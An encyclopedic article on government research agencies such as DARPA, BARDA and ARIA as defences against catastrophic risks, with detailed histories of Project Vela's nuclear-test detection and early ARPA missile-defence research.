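# Government research agencies and defences against emerging technological threats

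## What these agencies are and how their work could lower a risk

Government research agencies are public bodies whose main job is to commission or do research, rather than to buy equipment, regulate an industry or run operations. Several states fund them partly so that a defence exists by the time a dangerous technology arrives. The defence may be a sensor that detects a secret nuclear test, or a vaccine against a new virus. The gravest dangers are catastrophic risks, meaning the chance of an event that kills or harms millions of people, such as nuclear war, a severe pandemic or the loss of control over powerful AI.

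The best known of these agencies was set up after the Soviet Union surprised the United States by launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. On 7 February 1958 the US Department of Defense issued a directive creating the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) "for the direction and performance of certain advanced research and development projects" (quoted in Koeris, 2024). *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) gives a second motive, which was to fund promising ideas that needed longer to develop. The agency added "Defense" to its name in 1972 and has been called DARPA for most of the time since.

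DARPA now states its mission as "to create and prevent technological surprise". Preventing surprise is close to what a defence against catastrophe requires, but creating it is about gaining military advantage, and much of the agency's work has little to do with catastrophic risk. *Science and Technology Posture* (Michael, 2026), testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's technology chief, illustrates the year's work at DARPA with medical triage after mass casualties, drones that lift several times their own weight, and robots for dangerous battlefield tasks.

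### Four kinds of body

An agency on the ARPA model hires technical programme managers for a few years and lets each of them fund outside teams to work towards a set goal, with an end date. DARPA is the original. The American intelligence services have IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, and Britain has ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which calls its managers programme directors and has an AI safety programme. Time horizons vary among these agencies. IARPA (2026) presented the five new AI-focused programmes it announced in April as a way to fill present gaps in intelligence work, which is a shorter horizon than ARPA's founders had in mind.

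A state laboratory, such as one of the US Navy's warfare centres, employs its own scientists and owns its buildings. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's May 2026 hearing, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, the Navy official Dave Tremper described the centres' experienced technical staff as critical for turning research into equipment that survives at sea. He also said that many naval research facilities had outlived their expected lifespans and seen little new investment.

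The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays for the late development of medical countermeasures, which are vaccines, drugs or tests for use against an outbreak or a biological, chemical or nuclear attack. It also helps to buy the finished products. BARDA is part of the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), within the US health department. In *Defense Innovation and Research* (Highnam, 2021), DARPA's deputy director named BARDA among the bodies that carry out advanced development after DARPA's first investments.

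A government testing institute examines products that others make. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. According to the 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, the British ministry for science and technology, the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, employs over 100 technical staff and has access agreements with the major developers. Testing protects people only if the developer or the government acts on the findings.

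### How an ARPA programme runs

In the typical case, as Cheney and Van Atta (2019), in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, describe it, the Defense Department supplies the need and the technical community supplies a sense of what has become possible. The programme manager combines them into a set of projects with aggressive technical goals, a budget and a deadline, then has to persuade the office director and finally the head of the agency. To win approval the manager should be able to answer eight questions that George Heilmeier, director from 1975 to 1977, left behind. In paraphrase, DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* runs:

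1. What is the aim, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do this now, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new in the approach, and why should it succeed?
4. Who would care, and what would success change?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which mid-term and final "exams" will show whether it worked?

The list has no separate question about who will pay for the result once the programme ends or how an enemy could use it, although answers to the fourth and fifth questions could cover both.

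DARPA often begins with a "seedling", a small grant meant to move a concept from "disbelief" to "mere doubt". If the idea survives, a full programme follows, usually for three to five years. The agency runs no laboratories, so the work goes to outside teams. In fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, 62% went to industry, 18% to universities and 11% to federal laboratories and similar government performers. The programme manager sets milestones before the start and measures each team's progress against them. A project that misses them can lose its funding to a better one if the manager's superiors agree. Peer review is optional at DARPA, whereas programme managers at the National Science Foundation must use review panels and mostly follow the panels' rankings.

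The managers also serve limited terms of three to five years, and about a quarter leave every year. In 2021, about 100 managers oversaw a budget of $3.5 billion, or roughly $35 million a year each, which is a great deal of discretion for one official. Congress has made this arrangement easier by letting DARPA hire experts outside normal civil service rules and sign agreements outside normal procurement rules. These agreements bring in companies that would otherwise avoid government work. Critics say that rapid turnover destroys institutional memory and leads to duplicated work, and that managers who recruit their own successors tend to choose people from the same circles.

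The development of the first stealth aircraft shows the process at its best, but also how untidy it is. In 1974 Chuck Myers, a Pentagon official, told Robert Moore, the deputy head of a DARPA office, about his idea for a combat aircraft that radar could barely detect. Moore had a newly recruited manager, Ken Perko, ask aircraft makers for designs. Most offered slight improvements. DARPA paid for small studies, and Lockheed, which had not been invited, asked to take part without payment. By the summer of 1975 only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs. Heilmeier then refused to go further without the backing of the Air Force, which saw limited value in such a plane and had other priorities. Senior officials agreed that the Air Force would support the work as long as the money did not come out of its existing programmes, especially the F-16 fighter. The prototype programme, Have Blue,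 began in 1976 and led to the F-117A.

Cheney and Van Atta warn against generalising from such stories. Their nine cases were not a random sample, DARPA publicises its successes more than its failures, and several of the people they interviewed considered their own programme atypical. DARPA has also funded research on telepathic espionage and on a "mechanical elephant" to carry loads through the Vietnamese jungle.

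### What the main bodies cost

The table uses DARPA's own figures, ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*, DSIT's (2025) spending plans for British research, and the *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026) from ARPA-H, the American health agency modelled on ARPA. American fiscal years begin on 1 October of the previous calendar year, and British ones begin in April.

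| Body | Latest budget | Request or plan |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $4.322bn (FY2026) | $5.039bn (FY2027 request) |
| ARPA-H | | $945m (FY2027 request) |
| BARDA | $1.050bn (FY2026) | $654m (FY2027 request) |
| Project BioShield, which buys countermeasures | $850m (FY2026) | $725m (FY2027 request) |
| ARIA | £220m (2026/27) | £300m in 2027/28, £400m by 2029/30 |
| UK AI Security Institute | £60m (2026/27) | £60m a year to 2029/30 |

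Congress may not approve the American requests. Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, reported that Congress had passed a stopgap bill to keep the government running through 11 December 2026. In late October, Daniels (2026), in *FY 2027 Defense Funding*, still listed defence funding among the matters Congress had to settle after the elections.

BARDA's line looks worse than it is. About $105 million of the $396 million cut pays for salaries and expenses that would move to another line, which leaves a real reduction of some $291 million, or 28%. Even so, the request goes in the opposite direction from the government's own estimate of need. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* describes a plan in which federal health agencies put BARDA's needs at $33.2 billion over three years, against $5.3 billion if funding stays at the 2026 level.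 (That baseline, $1.8 billion a year, is close to the BARDA and BioShield lines together.)

The table omits IARPA because its funding is part of the classified intelligence budget. IARPA's parent office said in 2025 that it would cut its own spending by more than $700 million a year, the Associated Press reported in *Gabbard announces 40% cut to workforce at key U.S. intelligence office*. The state laboratories have no single funding total either. The Army's whole science and technology request for FY2027 is $2.773 billion.

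### From research to a lower risk

An agency's budget lowers a risk only if five conditions hold. Somebody has to foresee the threat early enough to start work on it, and the research has to succeed. An organisation with money and staff has to field the result before the threat arrives, and the fielded defence has to prevent some of the harm. Finally, the defence has to be one that no company or other government would have produced anyway. The agency deserves credit only for the difference between what happened and what would have happened without its work, which is called the counterfactual. If its work brings a defence forward by five years, it gets credit for the reduction in risk during those five years.

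The chain can be written as a product. The numbers below are invented, for a programme against a single threat that the agency has correctly foreseen:

| Link in the chain | Invented value |
|---|---|
| The research works | 30% chance |
| Someone fields the result in time, given that it works | 40% chance |
| Share of the risk that the fielded defence removes | 50% |
| Share of that benefit that is counterfactual | 50% |

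Multiplying gives 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03, so the expected reduction is 3% of the risk, not three percentage points. Suppose the threat had a 1% chance of killing ten million people over the coming decade. The expected toll would be 100,000 deaths, and the programme would lower it by 3,000. That could justify a large budget, even though there is only a 12% chance that the research works and someone fields it in time, and the programme will therefore most likely achieve nothing.

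Because the terms multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result. Raising the chance of fielding from 40% to 80% helps as much as doubling the chance that the research succeeds, and it may cost far less. The product should also include foresight, the chance that the agency picked a threat that turns out to be real. If that chance were 50%, the 3% would fall to 1.5%.

Any risk the research adds must be subtracted from this figure. The added risk does not depend on every link, because a method can leak or a pathogen escape even if nobody fields the defence. Suppose that success would also show attackers a technique and so raise the risk by 5%. At a 30% chance of success, the expected addition is 1.5%, which cancels half the gain. If there was an even chance that attackers would have learned the technique elsewhere, the expected addition falls to 0.75%, because the counterfactual discount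 applies to harm as well as benefit.

Nobody has such numbers for real programmes. The counterfactual is the hardest to estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the agency had done nothing. The arithmetic still helps to locate disagreements, since two people who differ about an agency's worth may agree on its science and disagree only about whether anyone will use the result.

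### Transition and the funding gap before it

Transition means handing a research result to an organisation that will pay for, field and maintain it. DARPA leaves most of that to others by design. The Pentagon sorts research spending by maturity, and nearly all of DARPA's money falls into the first three categories: basic research, applied research and advanced technology development. Its budget does not cover the next two, which fund component prototypes and the development of complete systems. A programme can therefore end with a successful demonstration of a technology that is still too immature for anyone to buy.

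The agency's independence widens the gap. Congress and the Pentagon kept ARPA separate from the Army, Navy and Air Force so that it could pursue ideas no service had asked for, which means that often no service is waiting for the result. A disruptive technology may threaten a service's existing plans, as stealth did, or fall outside every service's mission. The Congressional Research Service reports four factors that government auditors associated with success: demand for the technology, sustained DARPA interest in the field, active work with the future user, and achievement of clear technical goals. The auditors also found DARPA's records too inconsistent to give a reliable overall success rate.

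Demand is likely to be the weak point for defences against rare catastrophes. Unlike a pilot, who meets enemy radar on every mission, a hospital may never see the pathogen that a vaccine is meant to stop. Governments can act as the buyer, as they do for medicines through BARDA and Project BioShield, so cutting either programme would affect the chance of getting a medicine into use more than the chance of discovering it. On the military side, Michael points to a fund for buying proven technology that delivered more than $800 million across 32 projects in a year, and to a reorganisation that places DARPA and several other innovation bodies under his office's strategy. Closer alignment should help get research results into use, but it could also reduce DARPA's freedom to work on things that nobody wants yet.

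### Attack, defence and research that serves both

How much risk a fielded defence removes depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning the cost of an attack compared with the cost of stopping it. Cheap drones have made this a familiar military problem. To use invented prices, if a defender fires a $1 million interceptor at a $20,000 drone, the attacker comes out ahead financially even when the interceptor hits. Lasers and high-power microwaves appeal to the Pentagon because each shot costs little, which could make defence cheaper than attack. According to Michael's testimony, the department has pursued such weapons for decades and says it is only now close to fielding them at scale. Attackers adapt in the meantime, so the 50% in the worked example would not stay fixed.

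Dual-use research produces results that can serve both protection and attack. DARPA's Insect Allies programme aimed to protect crops by using insects to carry viruses that would change plants' traits within a single growing season. In 2018 a group of scientists and lawyers argued in the journal *Science* that the work seemed of little use to farming, and that simplified versions could yield weapons against almost any crop. DARPA replied that it aimed to respond quickly to threats to the food supply, that trials would stay inside secure greenhouses, and that it was not funding any open release. This reply addressed accidents and the agency's intentions, but not the critics' main point, which was what somebody else could build from the published method.

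One response is to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against, which writers on catastrophic risk call differential technology development. It does not require anyone to halt the dangerous technology, which may be impossible when rivals are working on it too. For example, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break codes that now protect secret data, so the Pentagon is speeding up the adoption of new encryption standards designed to withstand such a machine before an adversary has one. The approach suits encryption well because publishing a stronger code does not help an attacker break the old one. It is harder to apply in biology, where designing a countermeasure can require detailed knowledge of the threat, and an attacker may get that knowledge before the countermeasure is ready for patients.

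## Detecting nuclear tests: Project Vela

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. Fallout had created the demand for a ban. In 1954, debris from a 15-megaton American test had contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. But the American government wanted a way to detect cheating before it signed, and nobody knew how well cheating could be detected. From 1959, ARPA ran Project Vela to find out and then to build the equipment.

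Experts from both sides met in Geneva in July 1958. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (comprehensive test ban treaty) reports that they saw few problems with detecting tests in the air or the sea, which produce sound, radio waves or radioactive debris (Richards and Zavales, 1996). Deep underground explosions, like earthquakes, send out only seismic waves. The only evidence of what the waves from such an explosion looked like came from Rainier, a 1957 American test in Nevada with a yield of 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT.

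The experts accepted one method for telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the first wave should move the ground upward at all distant stations. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so some stations should record a downward movement first. On this basis, the conference recommended a world network of 160 to 170 land stations. The network's British designer expected it to identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more.

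That estimate lasted about four months. New Nevada tests in October 1958 suggested that ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes as previously thought would resemble an explosion of a given size, and that background noise would often hide the first movement of the ground. In January 1959 the Americans told the Soviet delegation that the network's real threshold was nearer 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, testified that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a 5-kiloton bomb. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, then calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity would weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. The Soviet negotiators asked why a country serious about a treaty would pay people to invent ways around it.

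### Two panels and a new programme

The White House asked a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner how research could improve the detection of underground tests. The panel reported in March 1959 that more and better instruments would help a great deal, and that exploding a bomb in a cavity would probably weaken the signal tenfold rather than 300-fold. It recommended modern instruments for 100 to 200 existing stations around the world, with a budget of about $18 million a year for seismology, plus $12 million a year for two years of experimental explosions. Until then, American support for pure seismology had been about $0.7 million a year. A second panel, under Wolfgang Panofsky, studied explosions in space and concluded that satellites could detect them, as Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023) recounts.

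On 2 September 1959 the Defense Department assigned research on detecting nuclear tests to ARPA, which was nineteen months old and had little expertise in seismology. The choice was partly political. Leaders of the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs, opposed limits on testing. The Air Force unit that already monitored foreign tests worked in secret, but the negotiators needed results they could show the Soviet side. That unit still supplied much of the technical knowledge, and some of its staff resented serving an agency that knew less than they did.

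*Vela Uniform* (Bates, 1961) put funding for the seismic programme at $10 million in its first fiscal year and at a rate of about $66 million a year in the next, which made it the largest earth-science project in the country. That rate cannot have lasted, because the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts the programme's total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, or roughly $20 million a year.

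ARPA divided Vela according to where a test might happen and where it would be observed from. Vela Hotel used satellites to look for explosions in space and, later, in the atmosphere. Vela Sierra used ground-based instruments to look for high-altitude explosions. Vela Uniform, by far the most expensive at first, dealt with underground tests.

### Satellites and the double flash

Space is a good place to detect a nuclear explosion because there is no air to absorb the radiation. The first Vela satellites therefore carried detectors for X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons. The Los Alamos weapons laboratory designed these detectors, Sandia built the electronics that selected which signals to record, and the company TRW built the satellites under an Air Force contract. The first pair orbited on opposite sides of the Earth, about 60,000 miles up.

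Early plans called for ten satellites just to show that the idea would work. The first pair showed that it did, so ARPA delayed the later launches and used the time to improve the sensors. U.S. Space Force's *Satellite Systems* records that even the least successful of the original satellites lasted ten times its six-month design life. Yet the threat they were built to detect may never have been serious. Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, thought it was nonsense that the Soviets would test behind the Moon or the Sun.

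The satellites became more useful when they turned towards the Earth. From the fourth pair, launched in April 1967, they carried optical sensors called bhangmeters, which could recognise an explosion in the atmosphere by its double flash. (DARPA's *Vela* credits the first pair with this ability, but Sandia Lab News, whose laboratory built the sensors, dates it to 1967.) The double flash arises in four steps:

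1. The bomb heats the air around it into a fireball, and the light peaks in under a thousandth of a second.
2. A shock wave races outward. The air it compresses becomes so hot that it turns opaque and hides the much hotter fireball inside, so the light dims.
3. As the shock wave expands and cools, the air becomes transparent again.
4. The fireball shines through in a second peak, which lasts much longer than the first.

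The bigger the bomb, the longer the gap between the peaks, so its length also gives an estimate of the yield. Lightning and meteors can be bright enough to trigger a sensor, but they rarely produce this pattern. France and China had not joined the 1963 ban and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980, so the sensors had real explosions to observe.

Vela Sierra was a smaller effort to detect explosions above the atmosphere from the ground. X-rays from such an explosion make the thin upper air glow and knock electrons loose from it, which disturbs radio signals. Instruments can pick up both effects.

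ARPA handed the satellites to the Air Force in 1971, and the last of them stopped operating in 1984. Sensors aboard missile-warning and GPS satellites took over the detection of nuclear tests. Few research projects move into permanent operation so smoothly, and this one did partly because the Air Force had managed the contract from the start. The satellites also recorded brief bursts of gamma rays from deep space, which opened a new field of astronomy.

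### The signal of 22 September 1979

Nobody has fully explained the most famous Vela detection. On 22 September 1979, a ten-year-old satellite recorded a double flash over the far south of the Atlantic or Indian Ocean. Suspicion fell on Israel, possibly with South African help. Neither country has acknowledged a test.

The Carter administration convened a scientific panel under Jack Ruina, who had directed ARPA in the early 1960s. The panel concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not a nuclear explosion. The satellite's two optical sensors had disagreed about the relative brightness of the flashes, which suggested a source close to the satellite, perhaps sunlight glinting off fragments from a tiny meteoroid that had hit it. Aircraft had also searched for radioactive debris and found none.

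Scientists at Los Alamos and the Naval Research Laboratory disagreed with the panel. Earlier double flashes had all come from real explosions, and the Navy's researchers found underwater sounds consistent with a blast near the Prince Edward Islands. In 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued that radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep that had grazed downwind strengthened the case for a test. Together, this evidence makes a test more likely than not. The panel's objection would have carried less weight if a second satellite had detected the flash, or if the first satellite's sensor for the radio pulse from an explosion had still been working. A monitoring system needs more than one kind of evidence for a government to act on its findings, particularly when the suspect is a friendly state.

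### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

The method the Geneva experts had relied on for underground tests turned out to be very unreliable. The first wave usually grows gradually out of the background noise, so an analyst often cannot tell whether the ground moved up or down first. The method that replaced it compares two kinds of wave.

Body waves travel through the Earth's interior, and the fastest of them, the P-wave, arrives first. Surface waves travel along the Earth's surface and vibrate much more slowly, about once every 20 seconds. Seismologists measure the strength of body waves by body-wave magnitude (mb) and that of surface waves by surface-wave magnitude (Ms). On both scales, one unit means a tenfold difference in the size of the wave. A shallow earthquake makes a large area of rock slip, which produces strong surface waves. An explosion is compact and brief, so its surface waves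 are weak relative to its body waves.

An American explosion beneath the Aleutian Islands in 1965 is a clear example. Seismologists would have expected an earthquake with the same mb to have an Ms of about 6.1, but the explosion's Ms was only 3.9. The gap of 2.2 units means that its surface waves were about 160 times smaller than those of a matching earthquake (10^2.2 ≈ 158). Most gaps are smaller. In Nevada the average was 0.8 units, which still makes an earthquake's surface waves more than six times larger.

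With good records from around the world, comparing body-wave and surface-wave magnitudes could distinguish explosions from earthquakes down to a body-wave magnitude (mb) of about 4.5. Researchers could set aside 90% of such events as earthquakes because they were deeper than 30 kilometres or well out at sea, and the magnitude comparison identified the rest. Romney had estimated 100 to 500 ambiguous events a year in the Soviet Union and China, but the number turned out to be approximately zero. The method requires measurable surface waves, which a very small or well-muffled explosion might not produce.

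### The standard seismograph network

Comparing magnitudes worldwide requires instruments that respond to the ground in the same way. In the late 1950s, most stations had their own equipment and did not share their paper records. Vela paid for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, which had about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey set up the stations with identical instruments that recorded around the clock. DARPA dates the network's development to later in the 1960s and the 1970s, but six of its stations had already recorded the first Soviet underground test on 11 October 1961.

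The stations recorded far more earthquakes than bombs, and these records changed earth science. Seismologists could now plot earthquakes accurately enough to see that most occur in narrow belts. They could also work out which way the rock had slipped by comparing the first ground movement recorded at many stations. This method was too unreliable for monitoring small explosions, but it worked well for larger earthquakes. On the mid-ocean ridges, it showed the sea floor moving as the new theory of plate tectonics predicted. *Vela Uniform as of Early 1963* (Bates and Pakiser, 1963) already reported better knowledge of the Earth's crust and upper mantle, seismometers on the ocean floor and new ways to combine signals from many instruments.

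None of this was Vela's purpose, but it probably would have come much later without the programme, because seismology had received so little money before. It is the part of Vela whose counterfactual value is easiest to defend.

### Did Vela make the 1963 treaty possible?

The Soviet Union ended a voluntary pause in testing on 1 September 1961 with its largest series so far, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later. By then Vela was beginning to produce results. In 1962 better records reduced the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and American negotiators, who had wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet soil, began to ask for fewer. By early 1963 they would accept 8 to 10, while Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered 2 or 3.

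The two sides never closed that gap. Instead they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and to leave underground tests alone. They signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, and it entered into force on 10 October. The first Vela satellites flew six days later, on 16 October. (DARPA puts the launch three days after the signing, but the real interval was about ten weeks.)

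Defense Media Network quotes Tony Tether, who directed DARPA from 2001 to 2009, as saying that the United States signed the treaty "only because of Vela Hotel", the satellite part of the project. He misdates the signing to April. It took place in August 1963, when no Vela satellite was yet in orbit, so only the prospect of the satellites could have influenced the decision. Robert Sproull, who became ARPA's director that year, made a more careful argument. President Kennedy needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, to win over the Senate. Sproull thought the Chiefs could give it because a credible agency was working on detection and had not exaggerated what it could do.

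Vela made the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty easier to ratify, because better monitoring was one of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's four conditions for supporting it. But the treaty would probably have succeeded without Vela. An official panel had already judged in 1962 that the United States could detect tests in the atmosphere and most of those under water, and the treaty contains no provisions for verification. The Cuban missile crisis had also made both governments readier to compromise, rising fallout had alarmed the public, and in July 1963 Khrushchev dropped his demand that a pause in underground testing accompany any partial ban.

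The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which benefited public health, but its effect on the risk of nuclear war is harder to judge. Richards and Zavales point out that the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the following three decades, about one a week, and conclude that the ban did not constrain the superpowers' weapons development. An extensive programme of underground tests was another of the Chiefs' conditions. A comprehensive ban could have slowed the arms race, but the belief that seismologists could not police it helped to prevent one.

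Seismology was better at detecting nuclear tests than official advisers said, and it improved fast. By the late 1960s it had reached the standard that the United States had asked for in 1963. With extra stations in Europe and Asia, comparing body and surface waves would probably have been good enough to police a ban on tests above magnitude 4.75, the limit under discussion in 1960. The research succeeded scientifically, but this discovery came too late for the negotiators.

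By the time the US government was able to detect underground tests well, it had lost interest in doing so. ARPA had built an enormous array of seismometers in Montana, and in 1965 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, provisionally backed a worldwide network of ten to twelve similar arrays. He had already reversed that decision when reviewers found the next year that smaller, cheaper arrays would work as well or better. Nobody pursued the smaller arrays with much urgency, because the military now wanted to test underground to develop missiles with several small warheads.

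ARPA's position inside the Defense Department also raised doubts about its neutrality. After a scientific meeting in 1970, ARPA replaced an optimistic summary of detection methods with a more cautious one, and Senator Clifford Case accused it of suppressing good news. He tried to move Vela to the government's arms control agency. That agency opposed the transfer because Vela cost as much as the agency's entire budget, and the Senate rejected it by 45 to 33 in 1972. ARPA had planned to wind the research down, but the dispute prolonged it.

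### The threshold treaty and the quarrel over Soviet yields

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Measuring yields fell mainly to seismologists, who had to convert seismic magnitude into kilotons. Sandia News lists the treaty among those that the Vela satellites helped to verify, but a satellite cannot measure the yield of an underground explosion.

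The conversion depends on the rock. Richards and Zavales give formulas for the two countries' main test sites, where m is the body-wave magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

- Nevada, in wet volcanic rock: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- East Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A Soviet test at the 150-kiloton limit would have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons and wrongly conclude that the test was about three times the limit. The formula overestimates Soviet yields because the upper mantle beneath Nevada is hotter and absorbs more of the seismic waves than the old, cold rock beneath Kazakhstan.

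American analysts corrected for the difference, but in the 1980s they disagreed over how large the correction should be. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Many academic seismologists replied that the official correction was too small and that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, which gave both sides a direct check on the seismic estimates. The treaty entered into force in 1990. The formula for East Kazakhstan, published in 1992, supports the academics' view that large readings from that site needed a substantial correction.

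A warning had come much earlier, in 1961, when a 3-kiloton American explosion in New Mexico salt produced larger seismic signals than a 5-kiloton one in Nevada. This was the first clear sign to American scientists that the relationship between magnitude and yield could vary from place to place. Calibrating for these differences takes years and has few advocates, but without it a government can mistake a permitted test for a violation.

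### The comprehensive ban

Negotiations for a full ban resumed in 1994, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It prohibits nuclear test explosions of any size. Its monitoring system has a planned 321 stations to detect seismic waves, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and airborne radioactive particles and gases. Of these stations, 170 are seismic, which happens to match the number of posts in the Geneva scheme of 1958.

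Vela is directly linked to the treaty's international data centre. ARPA had funded a Center for Seismic Studies, which the National Research Council identifies as the forerunner of the data centre's prototype. ARPA's part ended in 1996, after 37 years, far longer than the three to five years of a normal programme. *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban* (Jih, 2024), a talk by a State Department scientist, credits Vela and its successors at the Defense Department with the technical basis for all American test-ban negotiations. This claim is more modest than Tether's, and the record supports it better, since the programme gave negotiators the means to verify a ban but could not create the political will for one.

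The monitoring system detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which probably had a yield of less than a kiloton. The treaty is still not in force in late 2026, because 44 named countries must all ratify it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

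Restraint on nuclear testing has also become less secure. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to begin testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries, although his energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. In February 2026 American officials accused China of holding a secret test in June 2020 and muffling it by decoupling, the method Latter had described in 1959. The treaty's monitoring organisation replied that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart on the day of the alleged test, but that they were too weak for it to establish the cause.

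## Missile defence research: Project Defender, the Strategic Defense Initiative and Golden Dome

Alongside Vela, its programme to detect nuclear tests, ARPA ran Project Defender, its largest early programme, to find out whether anyone could shoot down an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). American governments have returned to that question several times since 1958. The American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that missile defence has cost about $400 billion so far, in 2020 prices, and concludes that nobody has yet shown a system to be effective against a realistic ICBM attack.

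An ICBM is easiest to see during its boost phase, when the engines burn brightly for three to five minutes, but an interceptor has to be close by to reach it in time. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, along with any decoys the missile has released. The warhead hits the ground less than a minute after re-entering the atmosphere.

### Project Defender and the decoy problem

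When ARPA opened, the Army was already developing a missile defence called Nike Zeus. ARPA was briefly responsible for it, but Roy Johnson, the agency's first director, handed it back because it was too close to a purchasing decision, and kept the research on unanswered scientific questions. According to *DARPA Technical Accomplishments* (1991), a history DARPA commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the White House also wanted an "honest broker". The Air Force built ICBMs and the Army built defences against them, so neither was a neutral judge of whether the defences would work.

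The main difficulty was telling warheads from decoys. In space, a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path because there is no air to slow them. In the atmosphere, drag slows a balloon of the same size and shape as a warhead, but with one two-hundredth of its mass, 200 times as sharply. A defender can wait for the air to slow the light decoys, but that leaves only seconds to hit the warhead. An attacker can also build heavier decoys, but can then carry fewer real warheads.

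To measure what radars and cameras could see of this, ARPA set up Project PRESS in 1959 on Roi-Namur, an island in Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. The Army had wanted to test Nike Zeus there against its own shorter-range missiles. York, at the Pentagon, ruled in 1960 that only real ICBM re-entry vehicles would fly into the area, so each Air Force test gave both services the same data. PRESS's first large radar, TRADEX, began operating in April 1962 and tracked its first ICBM in June. The staff soon found they could not analyse the results on the island between tests, and began airmailing the data to Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts.

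Defender also paid for early work on phased-array radar. An ordinary radar dish has to turn to face its target. A phased array steers its beam by varying the timing of signals from many small fixed antennas, so it can switch between many objects almost instantly. That mattered because a Nike Zeus installation could engage only one warhead at a time. Nike Zeus intercepted an ICBM in a test for the first time in July 1962, but President Kennedy decided later that year not to deploy it. The Institute for Defense Analyses thinks this limit was probably the main reason. ARPA's early measurements, which showed how hard decoys were to pick out, played a smaller part.

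The replacement, Nike X, followed an option that Jack Ruina, then ARPA's director, had laid out. It combined a phased-array radar with Sprint, a missile fast enough to be launched after the atmosphere had filtered out the light decoys. PRESS later confirmed that this approach was right. But Sprint and its longer-range partner, Spartan, both carried nuclear warheads, and the 1963 test ban prevented further tests of how the radars would cope with nuclear explosions overhead.

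### Better missiles and a treaty against defences

PRESS was set up to study defence, but from about 1963 it seems to have given priority to offence, and it helped to make American missiles harder to stop. Its second large radar, ALTAIR, was designed to imitate Soviet missile-defence radars and show how American warheads would look to them. A 1965 study funded by ARPA compared decoys with multiple independently targeted warheads and contributed to the decision to deploy the warheads, although the cost of missiles probably mattered more. By 1970 the Air Force had spent over $1 billion on ways to get through a Soviet defence, while ARPA had spent about $200 million on PRESS.

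In 1967 John Foster, by then the Pentagon's head of research, moved the largest part of Defender to the Army on the grounds that it had mostly met its objectives. The Army put former ARPA staff in charge of its advanced missile-defence research and kept Lincoln Laboratory running the Pacific site. The transfer was unusually complete, although some participants thought that much research remained and that ARPA should have kept control. The Pentagon had just proposed Sentinel, a "thin" defence against China, partly because studies suggested that Nike X technology could cope with simple Chinese decoys.

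Few of the scientists who knew the work believed it could protect against a Soviet attack. In January 1967 President Johnson asked the past and present White House science advisers and Pentagon research chiefs whether a defence against a full Soviet attack would work, and none of them recommended building one. In 1964 Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann had also argued, at a conference attended by Soviet scientists, that missile defences would drive both sides to build more missiles. Soviet leaders rejected that argument at first but later accepted it.

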